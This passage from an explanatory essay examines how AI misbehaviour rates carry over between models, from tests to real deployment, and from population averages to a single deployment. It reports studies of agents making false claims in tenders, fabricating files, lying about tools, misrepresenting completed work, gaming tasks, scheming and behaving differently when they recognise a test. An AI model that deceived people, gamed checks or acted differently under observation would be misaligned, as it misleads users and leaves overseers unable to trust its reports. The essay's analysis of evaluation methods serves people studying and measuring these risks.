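A later Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, covered more developers. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described agents with Chinese models deceiving people, copying themselves or testing their boundaries. It found no evidence that such agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

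In one experiment, agents bid for contracts in a simulated business tender. Each knew what its own product could do and what the customer wanted. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. After the agents learned from earlier rounds, deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three models.

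These three rates are so close that, if the models are exchangeable and independent, the 95% prediction interval for a similar model in the same tender is only about 72% to 94%. The four open models in the invented example gave a much wider interval, 0.2% to 94%, so even three models can support a useful prediction when heterogeneity is low. But the American models in the experiment produced similar results, so the tender, which rewarded winning a contract, seems to explain the high rates better than the developers' country does. A forecast for an untested American model should therefore be about as high.

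A second study in the review tested agents using Chinese and American models. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents in both groups guessed answers, substituted sources or fabricated files instead of admitting failure.

The review as a whole cannot support a comparison of misbehaviour rates, because Reuters looked for cases of misbehaviour and many of the experiments were designed to provoke it. Twenty studies that found a behaviour don't show how many others looked for it and found nothing, or how many similar studies of American models exist. Knowing how many studies tested each country's models would help, but the studies would also need to use comparable tasks.

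Counts of real incidents have a different weakness. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents in China might not become public. A lower count of known escapes could therefore mean that the models are safer, that they are less capable, or that fewer escapes are disclosed.

The Straits Times' headline continues "just like their US rivals", which keeps the comparison that readers need. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* describes the same investigation but mentions the American results only in the text. The shorter headline is accurate about the models tested, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Chinese agents are worse.

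### When one model is enough

A result from one model sometimes carries over to others, most clearly when the models have identical weights. Two unmodified copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL respond to a prompt in the same way under the same test conditions, apart from random variation, so a result for one copy applies to all of them.

Modified copies of a model need more care. Alice, a company that sells data for safety training and testing, reported in October 2026 that the developer AI21 had trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further in environments Alice built. By Alice's measure, the model's resilience to prompt injection rose by 41 points. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Alice's test may differ from Gray Swan's, so subtracting 41 from Nemotron's 94.3% would be a mistake. But if the result is roughly right, a model can inherit most of its weights from another and still have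 a very different rate.

The argument is weaker when two models share only a developer or a training method. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra in a similar way to GPT-5.6 Sol, because it released them less than two months apart. If that training led Sol to misbehave, the post argues, it would probably have affected Astra too. OpenAI says it changed the data mix in Astra's early training and the grading during reinforcement learning. The post gives a reason to test Astra for Sol's failures, but Astra's own results, such as those from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, are better evidence about Astra than its resemblance to Sol.

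A known common cause can also justify extending a result to a class. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked five Chinese models from different developers about ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. In English, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. The Chinese government requires companies to review their models for politically sensitive content, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour from a sixth Chinese model on the same subjects.

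The audit measured the difference between countries less well. NewsGuard tested ten Western models on only two of the ten claims, and almost all of the models contradicted both. A fair comparison would have used the same claims for both groups. The common cause also applies only to politically sensitive subjects, so it gives no reason to expect Chinese models to misreport refunds more often.

Some claims about a class follow from its definition and need no sample. For example, the developer of any current or future open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. How much harm this allows depends on the model's abilities and on who uses it, which vary across the class.

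### What a causal claim needs

Even a reliable difference between two classes would not show that the property defining them causes it. If open models keep doing worse on prompt injection, a buyer can reasonably expect a new open model to need more testing. But a lawmaker who wants to know whether closing the weights would make prompt injection succeed less often needs to know what causes the difference. Alice's result suggests that training is the cause, since AI21 changed the model's behaviour while the original weights stayed as open as before.

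The best evidence for a cause comes from pairs of models that differ in one property. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* used four pairs of open models to study the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the reasoning-trained model exploited flaws in the task more often, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 10% rate would rise to between 13.2% and 27%.

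Matching removes much of the variation that made the eight-model comparison so uncertain, because two models built on the same base have the same size and architecture and most of the same data. The design works only if the developer made no other change that matters, such as adding new safety training.

For the general claim, the sample size is the number of pairs. If reasoning training had no consistent effect and each pair were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, all four would show an increase one time in 16. The increases also vary widely, so the effect in a fifth pair could be much smaller or much larger than the average. The same study found that letting models reason for longer had only a weak effect, which suggests that the training matters more than the amount of reasoning. Developers of closed models have the versions from before and after reasoning training, so they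 could run the same comparison.

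## From test rates to rates in deployment

The helpdesk writer's last step is to generalize from test scenarios to real use. A test rate is rarely a good estimate of a deployment rate, partly because, as OpenAI warns in its system cards, developers choose scenarios likely to provoke failures.

Such tests exaggerate some rates far more than others, so readers can't estimate deployment rates by dividing every test rate by the same number. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an example. On prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rates were about 14 and 110 per 100,000 replies. The test exaggerated the rate of violent content by a factor of roughly 1,200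 and the rate of sexual content by roughly 60, which reversed their order.

Test and deployment rates also differ because tests and deployment involve different mixes of tasks, and because a model can detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

### Reweighting by use

An analyst who knows how people use a model can correct for the mix:

deployment rate = sum over contexts of (share of use × rate in that context)

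Suppose half the scenarios in the helpdesk test are refunds and half are order changes, and model A's 4% is the average of 7% for refunds and 1% for order changes. If refunds make up 20% of the failed tasks at the real helpdesk, A's expected rate there is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.2%. If model B's 2% is the average of 1% for refunds and 3% for order changes, its expected rate there is 2.6%, and A is the better choice.

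The formula works only if the contexts cover everything people do with the model. A context with 1% of use and a 50% failure rate adds half a percentage point to the total, which here would be almost a quarter of A's rate. Testers can't weight a context they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

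The shares also have to use the same unit as the rates. If testers measure failures per conversation, they need shares of conversations, not of messages or computing time, because a few long agent tasks can use as much computing time as thousands of chats.

The most demanding assumption is that the model fails as often in each context in the test as it does in the same context in deployment. If every refund scenario in the test involves a broken payment system, weighting refunds correctly won't make those scenarios typical. Correct weighting also won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test.

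### A safer model with a higher overall rate

A difference in use can also distort a comparison of real deployment rates, even without measurement error. This could happen if the developers of models P and Q each published the share of all uses in which their model fails.

| Model | Failures in chats | Failures in agent tasks | Share of use that is chat | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2% | 6% | 90% | 0.78% |
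| Q | 0.1% | 4% | 50% | 2.05% |

P's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.78%, and Q's is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%. Q fails less often than P in both chats and agent tasks, yet its overall rate is more than two and a half times P's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because agent tasks, which go wrong far more often than chats with either model, make up half of Q's use but only a tenth of P's.

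To compare the models themselves, an analyst applies the same mix to both, much as epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates between countries.

| Common mix | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% agent tasks | 0.78% | 0.49% |
| 50% chat, 50% agent tasks | 3.10% | 2.05% |

Q has the lower rate on both mixes, as it would on any other. The original figures are still correct, and they show how often each product currently fails. A company choosing between P and Q should use its own mix.

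The mix of chat and agent tasks may change after the company chooses a model. If it replaces P with Q and chat remains 90% of use, its overall rate falls from 0.78% to 0.49%. But if staff give Q more agent tasks because it is better at them, the overall rate will exceed 0.78% once chat falls below about 83% of use.

Comparing P and Q on a common mix of contexts adjusts only for differences between the contexts that the analyst distinguishes. Q's users might give Q easier agent tasks than P's users give P. If so, splitting agent tasks by difficulty could reverse the order of P and Q again.

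### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation, which avoids the need to list contexts. They drew messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. Common kinds of conversation appear in the sample more often than rare ones, so the average failure rate is already weighted by use.

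In the study, r(X → Y) is the rate when model X replies in conversations that users had with model Y. The study's forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2), the rate when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from the GPT-5.2 deployment. This forecast assumes that people will have similar conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, and the other nine included lying about tools, inventing facts and misrepresenting completed work. A GPT-5 model graded the simulated replies and, after release, the real ones, using the same instructions. The study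 therefore measures agreement between two graded rates, and the same grader error could affect both.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which are the ones that count, on 20 April. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

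### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests built from prompts that had caused earlier failures. Nine categories of disallowed content across three releases gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

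Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. The tests for extremist content found no failures in any of the four models, so they showed no change, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The 13 cases are also not independent, since hate and extremism each appear three times. Across all 27 comparisons, the score was 20 to 16.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which behaviours were common would also achieve a high correlation.

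A stricter test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than GPT-5.2's real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). These four categories show why, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
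| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, a change that could not have been predicted from the old rate. But it did worse than the old rate on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools. Most of its remaining shortfall against the old rate comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

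The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its accuracy on large changes is a strength because those changes matter most to a decision about release, but the developer learns which categories had them only after the release.

The simulation also predicted rates more accurately than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmed because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. It also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and publishing them makes the other results more credible.

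### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users' conversations change. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Because those conversations come from the same deployment as the real rate, the gap between r(5.4 → 5.4) and the real rate measures the simulation's flaws. The gap between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) measures the effect of using the older model's conversations.

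Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the public product, and says it has since fixed the problem.

If a flaw affects both models equally, an analyst can avoid some of the error by using only the simulated change between them. For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But for sexual content, the same method gives 81, which is further from the real rate of 110 than the direct forecast of 92.

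Agents are harder to simulate because their results depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model made up the tools' responses, and a third tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had little information about the original session, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

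Misbehaviour rates for simulated and real GPT-5.4 sessions were also similar. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for a model whose real sessions the simulator can consult. If a new model takes a different approach to the task, the simulator will have to produce responses that no record contains.

### Before and after a release

Williams and colleagues tracked actual weekly rates during the deployments of the three earlier models. Their most awkward finding for anyone comparing models is that the median variation was greater within one model's deployment than between successive models. The change between models was greater only among the categories that varied most, those above the 75th percentile.

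OpenAI updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so changes in users' behaviour can't explain all the variation. Whatever the cause, a lower rate after a release is weak evidence that the new model is safer if the old model's rate often changed that much before the release.

Suppose an old model's rates in its last four weeks are 40, 60, 50 and 70 per 100,000 replies, and its successor's in the next four are 50, 35, 55 and 40. The average falls from 55 to 45. With a million replies a week, this fall is more than six standard errors if an analyst treats every reply as independent, but only about 1.3 if the analyst treats each week as one observation. Significance with eight weeks requires 2.4. The second calculation is closer to the truth, though it still ignores that neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

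The best remedy is to run both models in the same weeks and assign users to them at random. An easier one is to have both models continue the same set of conversations, so that both are measured on the same mix, as in the calculation for P and Q. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* recommends this method because changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons. If a developer has only before-and-after rates, it should at least publish the weekly figures.

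The weekly variation also affects the study's scores. GPT-5.4's real rates came from two weeks in March 2026 and GPT-5's from about three months. A rate that changed by 10% might have moved in the other direction if the team had sampled different weeks, so the results for large changes are more reliable.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can affect even a test with the right mix of tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work instead of about the task. OpenAI found that it increased in o3 and newer models during training aimed at improving capabilities.

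Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and searched that reasoning for metagaming.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
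| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the older tests are by all three measures. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A new model might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style, and the table can't rule that out. OpenAI has since acknowledged that inconsistent tool responses can also reveal a simulation, and that more capable models are better at spotting them.

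A test can overstate how often a model misbehaves in deployment. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which Hsu and Arnesen compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with roughly matching cases from real Codex use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test cases and only 5–24% of real ones. People usually worry about the opposite error, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, which would make test rates too low.

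The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of the attempts where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The two groups of attempts may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the guess caused the difference.

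OpenAI reports that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in deployment. However, the gap between test and deployment differed by up to 27 points between models, so a ten-point lead in the test could disappear or reverse in deployment.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, the model with the lower test rate can have the higher rate in deployment. In an invented example, Model R misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and 2% when it does, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its test rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. Model S's rates are 6% and 2%, but it recognises only 20% of tests, so its test rate is 5.2%. R looks safer, but if neither model suspects a test in real use, R will misbehave in 10% of cases and S in 6%.

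The reweighting formula applies here too, with the model's awareness of being tested as the context. Testers can't apply the correction just by keeping the runs whose transcripts don't mention a test, because those runs may contain easier scenarios and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

### Public conversations and other developers

Only a developer has access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Three newer OpenAI models each continued 100,000 of these conversations, and the team compared the resulting rates with those in ChatGPT.

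The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent private conversations.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in deployment, although the original conversations came from much older models. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which include misrepresenting completed work, as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so it has little that resembles an agent processing refunds.

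Anyone can give a public set of conversations to models from different developers, which is a big advantage over private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 such conversations to 15 models from four companies, and a GPT-5.4 model judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

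That agreement is striking for two such different methods, but it doesn't show that either ranking matches real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty, more than rare and serious failures. They were able to check WildChat against real rates only for OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations also came from people using OpenAI's models, and other companies' users may ask for different things.

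The judge is another concern, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge the risk of "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

No one appears to have independently replicated the main study. An outside team would need private conversations from before and after a release, but other developers have the data to try a replication on their own models. The nearest parallel to the helpdesk is at the digital bank Nubank, which simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before it releases changes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls. Nubank uses the simulations, which are not meant to reproduce production perfectly, to choose which versions to try on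 customers. It then uses live results to decide whether to deploy them.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would help. Testers can also oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, which Williams and colleagues propose for future versions.

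Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in one in 1,000 of those and one in 10 million of the rest, so its true rate is about 1 per 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain no failures about a third of the time. If testers instead take 50,000 marked and 50,000 unmarked conversations, they should see about 50 failures, nearly all in the marked group. The raw rate of 50 per 100,000 is about 50 times too high, but weighting each group by its share of use corrects it:

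0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 1 per 100,000

The standard error falls from about the size of the rate to about a fifth of it. Any method that selects conversations because they are informative, such as OpenAI's LASER, needs this kind of correction before the share of failures it finds can be used as a deployment rate.

The unmarked group is the weak point of the corrected estimate. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 50,000 unmarked conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 per 100,000, six times the corrected estimate. If the classifier misses a kind of failure that nobody anticipated, oversampling the marked conversations makes that failure harder to find.

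Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's outputs. Testers draw responses from an altered process that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered process. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared this with other methods in the simplest setting, the choice of a single token (a word or part of one). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular query. Anthropic has instead extrapolated from the failure probabilities of a small set of prompts to the much larger number in deployment. To turn results for particular queries into a deployment rate, testers still need to know how often users send similar queries.

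## From a population rate to one deployment

A developer could know exactly how often its model fails across all the companies that use it and still not know how often it fails at one of them. For the helpdesk, the overall rate is only a starting estimate, and a trial on the helpdesk's own tickets can improve it quickly.

### A correct average that fits no one

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a deployment of the same model and give it the same number of tasks. In 990 of the deployments, the model fails in 0.01% of tasks, and in the other ten it fails in 5%. The average failure rate is:

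0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

A company should expect about one failure in 10,000 tasks if it runs one of the 990 deployments and about 500 if it runs one of the ten. If it used the population rate as its own, it would expect six, but only about one company in 2,000 would see exactly six.

An insurer covering all 1,000 companies at a single price would still need the average, as would a developer estimating the total number of failures. The average is also the right probability of failure on one task for a company that knows only that its deployment is one of the 1,000. But it misleads over many tasks, because about 83% of the failures occur in ten deployments. At a steady rate of 0.06%, a company would have a 0.25% chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without a failure, whereas a randomly chosen company in this example has a 36% chance.

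### The ecological fallacy

Group figures can also mislead people about which properties go together. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. He measured the correlation of race and birthplace with illiteracy across regions and states, and then across individuals. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship, and a negative figure means one property tends to go with the absence of the other.

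| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, but immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (about 10% against 3%). Both can be true if immigrants settle mainly where few native-born people are illiterate.

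The individual relationship can't be inferred from the regional figures because they contain only totals. In New England, the census counted 76,000 black residents and 244,000 illiterate people among 6.7 million people aged ten and over. Those totals would be the same whether none of the black residents were illiterate or all of them were. In fact, 4,000 of them were illiterate. Robinson concluded that researchers cannot validly substitute correlations between groups for correlations between individuals.

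This mistake is now known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose a developer publishes failure rates by industry, and the rates are higher in industries where more deployments can issue payments. Customers could conclude that payment access causes failures. It may, but those industries might also have messier records, and most of the failures might occur in deployments without payment access. To find out, the developer would have to compare deployments with and without payment access within each industry.

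According to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*, the term dates from 1958 and has become shorthand for doubts about any use of area-level data. That usage is too broad, because a company that starts from 0.06% for lack of a better estimate commits no fallacy, as long as it revises the estimate when it learns more and doesn't assume that its own rate is 0.06%.

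### The dispute over violent offenders

Forensic psychologists have argued about a similar inference from groups to individuals. To judge whether a violent offender will offend again, some use actuarial tools, which score a person on a fixed list of items and give the rate at which earlier offenders with similar scores reoffended. The developers of one tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorted about 600 offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) committed another violent act.

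Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) point out in *Authors' reply*, their response to critics, that these tools inform life-and-death decisions about individuals. In their original paper, they calculated two 95% intervals for each category. For the fifth, the interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for any single member. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

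The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, replied that the individual interval is meaningless. Hart and his co-authors had calculated it by putting a sample size of one into Wilson's formula for the interval around a rate, which amounts to supposing that 35% of one person reoffended. The same calculation for a coin known to be fair would put the chance of tails between 5% and 95%, even though that chance is known to be 50% and only the outcome of the next toss is uncertain.

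Imrey and Dawid also make a more basic objection, that no method can derive an interval for one person's risk from data with one outcome per person, because such data don't show how much individuals' risks differ. Suppose 60% of a group reoffend. Every member might have had a 60% chance of reoffending, or 60% of them might have been certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. Researchers who record one outcome per person would see the same pattern either way. For instance, the chance that two randomly chosen members both reoffend is 36% in both cases. Several outcomes per person would distinguish the two cases, because in the second each person would do the same thing every time.

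Hart and his co-authors were right that a group's rate doesn't settle the risk of any one member, but their intervals don't measure how uncertain that member's risk is. A tool can also be useful without being precise about individuals. Imrey and Dawid point out that if courts can tell higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones and act on the difference, violence will fall, even if nobody knows which offenders would have committed it. They take no position on whether courts should use such tools, which may be open to other objections, such as that they build discrimination into a score.

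Their argument about repeated outcomes applies to AI. Suppose a developer can check 100,000 tasks. If it checks one task from each of 100,000 deployments like those in the example, it should find about 60 failures and learn the average rate, but not how the rate varies between deployments. If it checks 100 tasks from each of 1,000 deployments, it should still find about 60 failures, but about 50 of them will come from the same ten deployments. The developer could then fix those ten and bring the average down to 0.01%.

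### Evidence about groups and evidence about cases

Courts face this problem with almost every scientific expert. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) distinguish framework evidence, which is general findings, from diagnostic evidence, which concerns whether the case in court is an instance of those findings. In their example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. One expert testifies that research puts the best age for a mammogram between 40 and 50. Another, who has seen hundreds of patients, testifies that the doctor should have recommended one to this woman when she was 35. Faigman and colleagues argue that judges should apply different standards to the two kinds of testimony.

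An expert may be able to provide one kind and not the other. Scientists can study whether benzene causes cancer, but a summary by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience notes that it is exceedingly difficult to tell whether benzene caused a particular case of leukaemia. (Imrey and Dawid worked with the same network, so their paper and the legal one are not independent of each other.)

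In these terms, a system card is framework evidence, while "Our helpdesk will misreport one failed task in 25" is a diagnostic claim. Whoever makes that claim has to know the helpdesk's tools, instructions and customers, not just how to measure a model's average rate.

### What an operator can do that a court can't

An operator can give a deployment a hundred tasks in an afternoon, using a copy of the company's systems so that no customer loses money, then reset everything and repeat the test. A court cannot repeatedly release an offender to see what happens, so a deployment is more like a patient with migraines in this respect. Imrey and Dawid use migraines and epileptic seizures as examples of events that recur often enough for doctors to estimate a patient's own risk from past episodes, provided the condition is stable.

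The main difficulty with AI deployments is that they may not stay the same. The developer may update the model, the company may rewrite the instructions, and customers may start to ask for different things. A trial also has the problems of any other test, including the chance that the model recognises that it is being tested.

The operator knows far more about why deployments differ than a psychologist knows about why offenders differ. Two deployments of one model have the same weights, so any difference in their rates must come from what surrounds the model or from the tasks it receives. The operator can inspect most of that and change much of it.

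### How much the same model varies

In several tests, a model's rate changed a lot when only the set-up changed. OpenAI's approval policy, for example, more than halved Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes in simulated office work. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they tested schemed much more often when given a long-term goal in their instructions.

The most systematic evidence is about scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct questions and with three scaffolds, using 60,112 graded answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then combines the answers.

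Some models' scores changed much more than those averages. On the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An operator who applied the average effect of map-reduce to Llama 4 would have wrongly expected its score to fall. *Safety Under Scaffolding* therefore recommends testing each configuration separately.

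Some of the change under map-reduce may reflect how the benchmark works rather than how the model would treat a real user. The questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the separate calls. In a follow-up experiment, asking the same questions without options, which also required a different grading method, changed the scores on three of the five benchmarks by roughly 5 to 20 points. The paper also cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

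These studies all compare set-ups in tests, and none measured how rates vary among companies' real deployments. OpenAI's study of real ChatGPT conversations left out business accounts and API traffic. The split into 990 good deployments and ten bad ones is therefore only an illustration, and the true spread could be much narrower or wider.

### Updating on a local trial

Suppose one of the 1,000 companies tests its own deployment on 100 tasks. Before the trial, the chance that it has a high-rate deployment is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

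new odds = old odds × (chance of the result at 5%) / (chance of the result at 0.01%)

If all 100 tasks succeed, the two chances are 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and 0.9999^100, or 99%. The probability of a high rate falls from 1% to about 0.006%. The same calculation works for any number of failures:

| Failures in 100 tasks | Probability of a high-rate deployment | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1% | 0.06% |
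| 0 | 0.006% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 94% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 5% |

One failure in 100 tasks is weaker evidence of a high failure rate than it might seem. A task is 500 times as likely to fail in a high-rate deployment as in one that fails once in 10,000 tasks, but the 99 successes count heavily against a high rate. A second failure would be very hard to explain as bad luck in the low-rate deployment.

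Much of the reassurance from a clean trial comes from what the company already knew about the group. By the rule of three, 100 clean tasks on their own are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The company in the example can draw a stronger conclusion only because it knows that nearly all deployments fail in 0.01% of tasks and the others fail in 5%.

### Partial pooling

Real deployments are unlikely to have only two possible rates. When rates vary more smoothly, analysts can use partial pooling, which combines a deployment's own results with the group average, as hierarchical models do for a new AI model. In a simple version, the group average counts as a certain number of extra tasks, k:

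estimate = (n × local rate + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of local tasks, and k depends on how much the rates differ between deployments. If the rates have group average m and variance v, and follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), then k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose that deployments of model A misreport 4% of failed tasks on average, and the helpdesk's trial finds nine misreports in 100 failed tasks. The estimate for the helpdesk depends on the spread:

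| Standard deviation between deployments | k | Estimate for the helpdesk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 1,000 | 4.5% |
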